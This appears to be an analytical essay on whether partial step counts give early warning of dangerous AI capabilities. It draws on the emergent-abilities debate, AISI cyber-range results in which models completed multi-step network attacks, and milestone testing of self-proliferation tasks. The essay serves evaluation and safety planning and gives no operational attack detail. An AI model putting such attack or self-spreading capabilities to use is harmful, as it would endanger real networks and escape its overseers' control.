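One argument for graded scores is that they can show a model getting close to a dangerous ability before it first completes a dangerous task. This seems plausible because a model usually has to complete the early steps of an attack before it reaches the last one.

Simple arithmetic supports the idea that partial progress gives warning of complete success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps in a fixed order and a trial ends at the first failure. If a model passes each step independently with probability s, it completes the whole attack with probability s^32, and the mean number of completed steps is s + s² + … + s^32.

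| Success rate per step | Mean steps completed | Trials that complete all 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the mean number of steps completed, but a tester who runs ten trials at 90% will still see no completions about 70% of the time. Raising the rate again to 98% increases the completion rate from 3% to 52%. A tester who records only completions therefore sees nothing for a long time and then a sudden jump, while one who records steps sees a fairly steady climb.

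The success rate would also show a model approaching complete success if the tester could run enough trials. But if the model has a 90% chance of completing each step, the tester needs 86 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one complete success. At 80% per step, the tester needs about 3,800.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about sudden jumps in capability since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to the paper, extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

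In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises smoothly with model size. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the success rate is roughly the fifth power of the rate per digit, by the same reasoning as in the 32-step calculation. Raising the rate per digit from 50% to 90% then raises the success rate from about 3% to 59%.

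"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether all-or-none scoring could explain apparent jumps in ability, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. The share of exactly correct answers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by how many digits were wrong. With more test questions, the smaller models sometimes succeeded where earlier tests had found no ability. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-none.

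The calculation assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit is untrue. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) collects evidence that errors are correlated and that only a few words or word fragments in a text decide the result. In one measurement it cites, 9% of the words and fragments were "key", and how well a model predicted the other 91% had almost no relation to its success at tasks. If attacks are similar, three of the 32 steps might matter and the rest might be routine.

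Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) followed language models during training and found that their handling of syntax improved sharply, even on a continuous measure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve at all below a minimum number of layers. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

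### Abilities that only some training runs acquire

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why both sides are partly right. Developers usually train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

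At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump if one model happened to fall in the failing group and the next larger one in the successful group. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

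This is a quantal dose-response curve in which the subjects are training runs and the dose is model size. A developer that trains a single large model has a sample of one, so its model may fail at a size where another run would have succeeded. The failed model's graded score can be low even though success is already possible at that size. In the addition experiment, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most runs did.

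The evidence comes from small models, because training a frontier model 200 times would cost far too much. Zhao and colleagues took an existing language model with half a billion parameters, randomised some of its layers 80 times and trained it further each time, and found that the runs fell into two groups. But much of the difference between the groups was whether the model had learned to answer in a multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability.

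### One hard step

The equal-step calculation is also misleading if one step is much harder than the others. The attacks in the table below all have the same completion rate, but the difficulty is distributed differently across their steps.

| Where the difficulty lies | Mean steps completed | Trials that complete all 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step has a 95% success rate | 15 | 19% |
| Only step 5 is hard (19% success rate) | 9 | 19% |
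| Only step 17 is hard (19%) | 19 | 19% |
| Only step 32 is hard (19%) | 31 | 19% |

If step 5 is the only obstacle, every trial ends at step 4 until a model gets past step 5 and completes the attack, so the step count gives no warning. If step 32 is the only obstacle, the mean step count stays at 31 until a model gets past that step, which could take years. The developer then has a warning but can't tell from it when a model will complete the attack.

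### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks, provide a real example. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives step counts for The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts, while the later version finished 6.

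The equal-step calculation is roughly right here. A mean of 16 steps corresponds to about 95% success per step and a 22% completion rate, and a mean of 22 steps corresponds to about 98% success per step and a 46% completion rate. Together these rates predict about 7 completions in the 20 attempts by Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, but there were 3. If all steps were equally hard, 3 or fewer completions would occur only about 5% of the time, so some steps are probably much harder than others.

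Opus 4.6's score of 16 can reasonably count as a warning, since the next leading model finished the attack. Most of the rise from 16 to 22 comes from Mythos Preview's three completed attempts, so the rise can't count as a warning. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got.

A mean of 16 is also hard to interpret by itself. If the ten attempts ended at many different steps, the model was generally unreliable, and a modest improvement would produce completions. If nearly all ended at step 16, there was an obstacle there, and the mean does not show how close the model was to overcoming it.

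AISI also plots the mean number of steps against tokens used. According to The Decoder, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens, the largest budget tested, and AISI expects further gains with more. Because the curve has not flattened, it can't show whether a larger budget would lead to completion or only to a few more steps.

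A bend in the curves at 10 million tokens could come from a smaller sample, because several models had fewer attempts beyond that point. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond it.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, shows that an early obstacle can hide how well a model would do on later steps. The range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The later version completed the range. The first version's low step count accurately recorded how far it got, but gave almost no information about its skill at the industrial part.

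### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the hardest so far, a company network with stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

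At one-sided 95% confidence, twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78%, and eleven out of eleven imply at least 76%. None of the three models had an intermediate success rate. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

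The jump doesn't prove that the underlying skill appeared suddenly. In the equal-step calculation, a rise from 93% to just over 99% per step takes the completion rate from 10% to 76%. But Zero Energy has no agreed list of steps, so nobody can do this calculation for it.

The Last Ones has a planned attack route, so testers could count the steps along it. When there is no planned route, a tester has to choose milestones without knowing which ones a successful attack will pass through. Zero Energy, for example, has three separate parts (corporate, management and research), and the goal was administrative control of the research part. A tester could have counted how many parts the model controlled, but a model might reach the research part without taking over both of the others.

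Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a mistake in the network's configuration let models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outer ones. If a tester had made control of an outer machine the first milestone, a run could have succeeded completely without reaching it.

Testers probably also couldn't see much of the progress from the state of the network. AISI found that the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A failed run in which the model came close to an important discovery would have the same milestone count as one in which it learned nothing. Experts could read the logs and award marks for useful discoveries, but until someone has solved the range, they can't be sure which discoveries are useful. With successful runs to compare,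 testers could go back to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and check whether it had been close. That would help them design the next range, but it would come too late to warn them about this one.

Other evidence did give some warning. AISI's cyber time horizon had already risen faster than its earlier trends. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a potential shift in its models' cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" but not "Critical". To be rated "Critical", a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

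Zorz lists several caveats that affect how much danger these results show. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and the configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Most of these caveats suggest that a real network would be harder to attack, but a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens and cost $168, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

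### Testing each stage separately

Starting trials partway through a task can prevent an early obstacle from blocking the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with tasks related to a model's ability to spread and sustain itself. They divided each task into milestones, prepared a computer as if the model had reached the start of each one, and ran ten trials from every starting point. They multiplied the estimated success rates to estimate how often the model would complete the whole task.

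On a task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten trials at each milestone, which gave an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. Forty failed trials of the whole task would have given an upper limit of about 9% by the same statistical method, so the milestones appear to provide far more information for the same number of trials.

Much of that gain depends on the prepared stages resembling the ones a model would reach by itself. Højmark and colleagues found, also in 2024, that estimates from milestones can understate how often models complete the whole task. Correlation between stages could produce this result. For example, a model might pick a good approach in half of its trials and a bad one in the other half, and pass each of four milestones 90% of the time with the good approach and 10% with the bad one. If each milestone is tested in separate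 trials, the model passes each one 50% of the time, and multiplying the four rates gives an estimate of 6%. But if the model keeps its first approach throughout the whole task, its true completion rate is 33%.

The error can also go the other way. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put those tasks in sequence or fix their own errors. A prepared starting point may contain none of the problems a model would have created on the way there.

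### Partial scores and completed tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0*, the computer-use test with about 27 checkpoints per task, gives both a success rate and a graded score for nine combinations of model and settings. Some settings let the model take several actions per turn.

| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% |
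| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions | 54.8% | 20.6% |

Across all nine rows, the partial score predicts completion well (correlation 0.93), but it mostly separates the weak models from the strong ones. Four rows have partial scores within 0.6 points of each other but completion rates from 13.0% to 18.5%. That range is 14 to 20 of the 108 tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference.

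These results also show how badly the assumption that checkpoints are independent can fail. A model that independently passed each of 27 checkpoints 55% of the time would complete fewer than one task in ten million. Claude Opus 4.8 completed one in five, because it did nearly everything right on some tasks and much less on others. A developer who multiplied the average checkpoint rates together would have been far too confident that the model would complete no tasks.

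Completion rates fall furthest behind partial scores on the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any task over 163 minutes. The models often lost track of instructions, missed new information, or failed to check their work, and they spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors. These failures can prevent completion even after a model has passed most of the checkpoints. A model with a high partial score on a long task may therefore have ordinary competence but lack the care that completion requires.

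### How much warning a developer gets

A rising step count is a useful warning if difficulty is spread over many known steps and the later steps need similar skills to the early ones. The Last Ones came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Testers can check for them by looking at where trials end and by starting some trials at later points. If a model passes most of the later stages but is stuck at an early one, a single improvement could suddenly raise completions, so the developer should prepare even though the step count is low.

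A low step count is much weaker as evidence of safety. The model may be stuck before the part it would do well, as in Cooling Tower, or it may find a route the tester didn't anticipate.

Even under favourable conditions, the warning can be short. If each new model halves the failure rate per step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the completion rate on a 32-step attack rises from 3% to 19% to 44%. The second model completes about half of the steps on average, so a developer that waits for that score already has a model that finishes the attack in 19% of trials. Repeated attempts shorten the warning further. The first model completes fewer than nine steps on average, but it has about a 50% chance of finishing at least once in 20 independent attempts.
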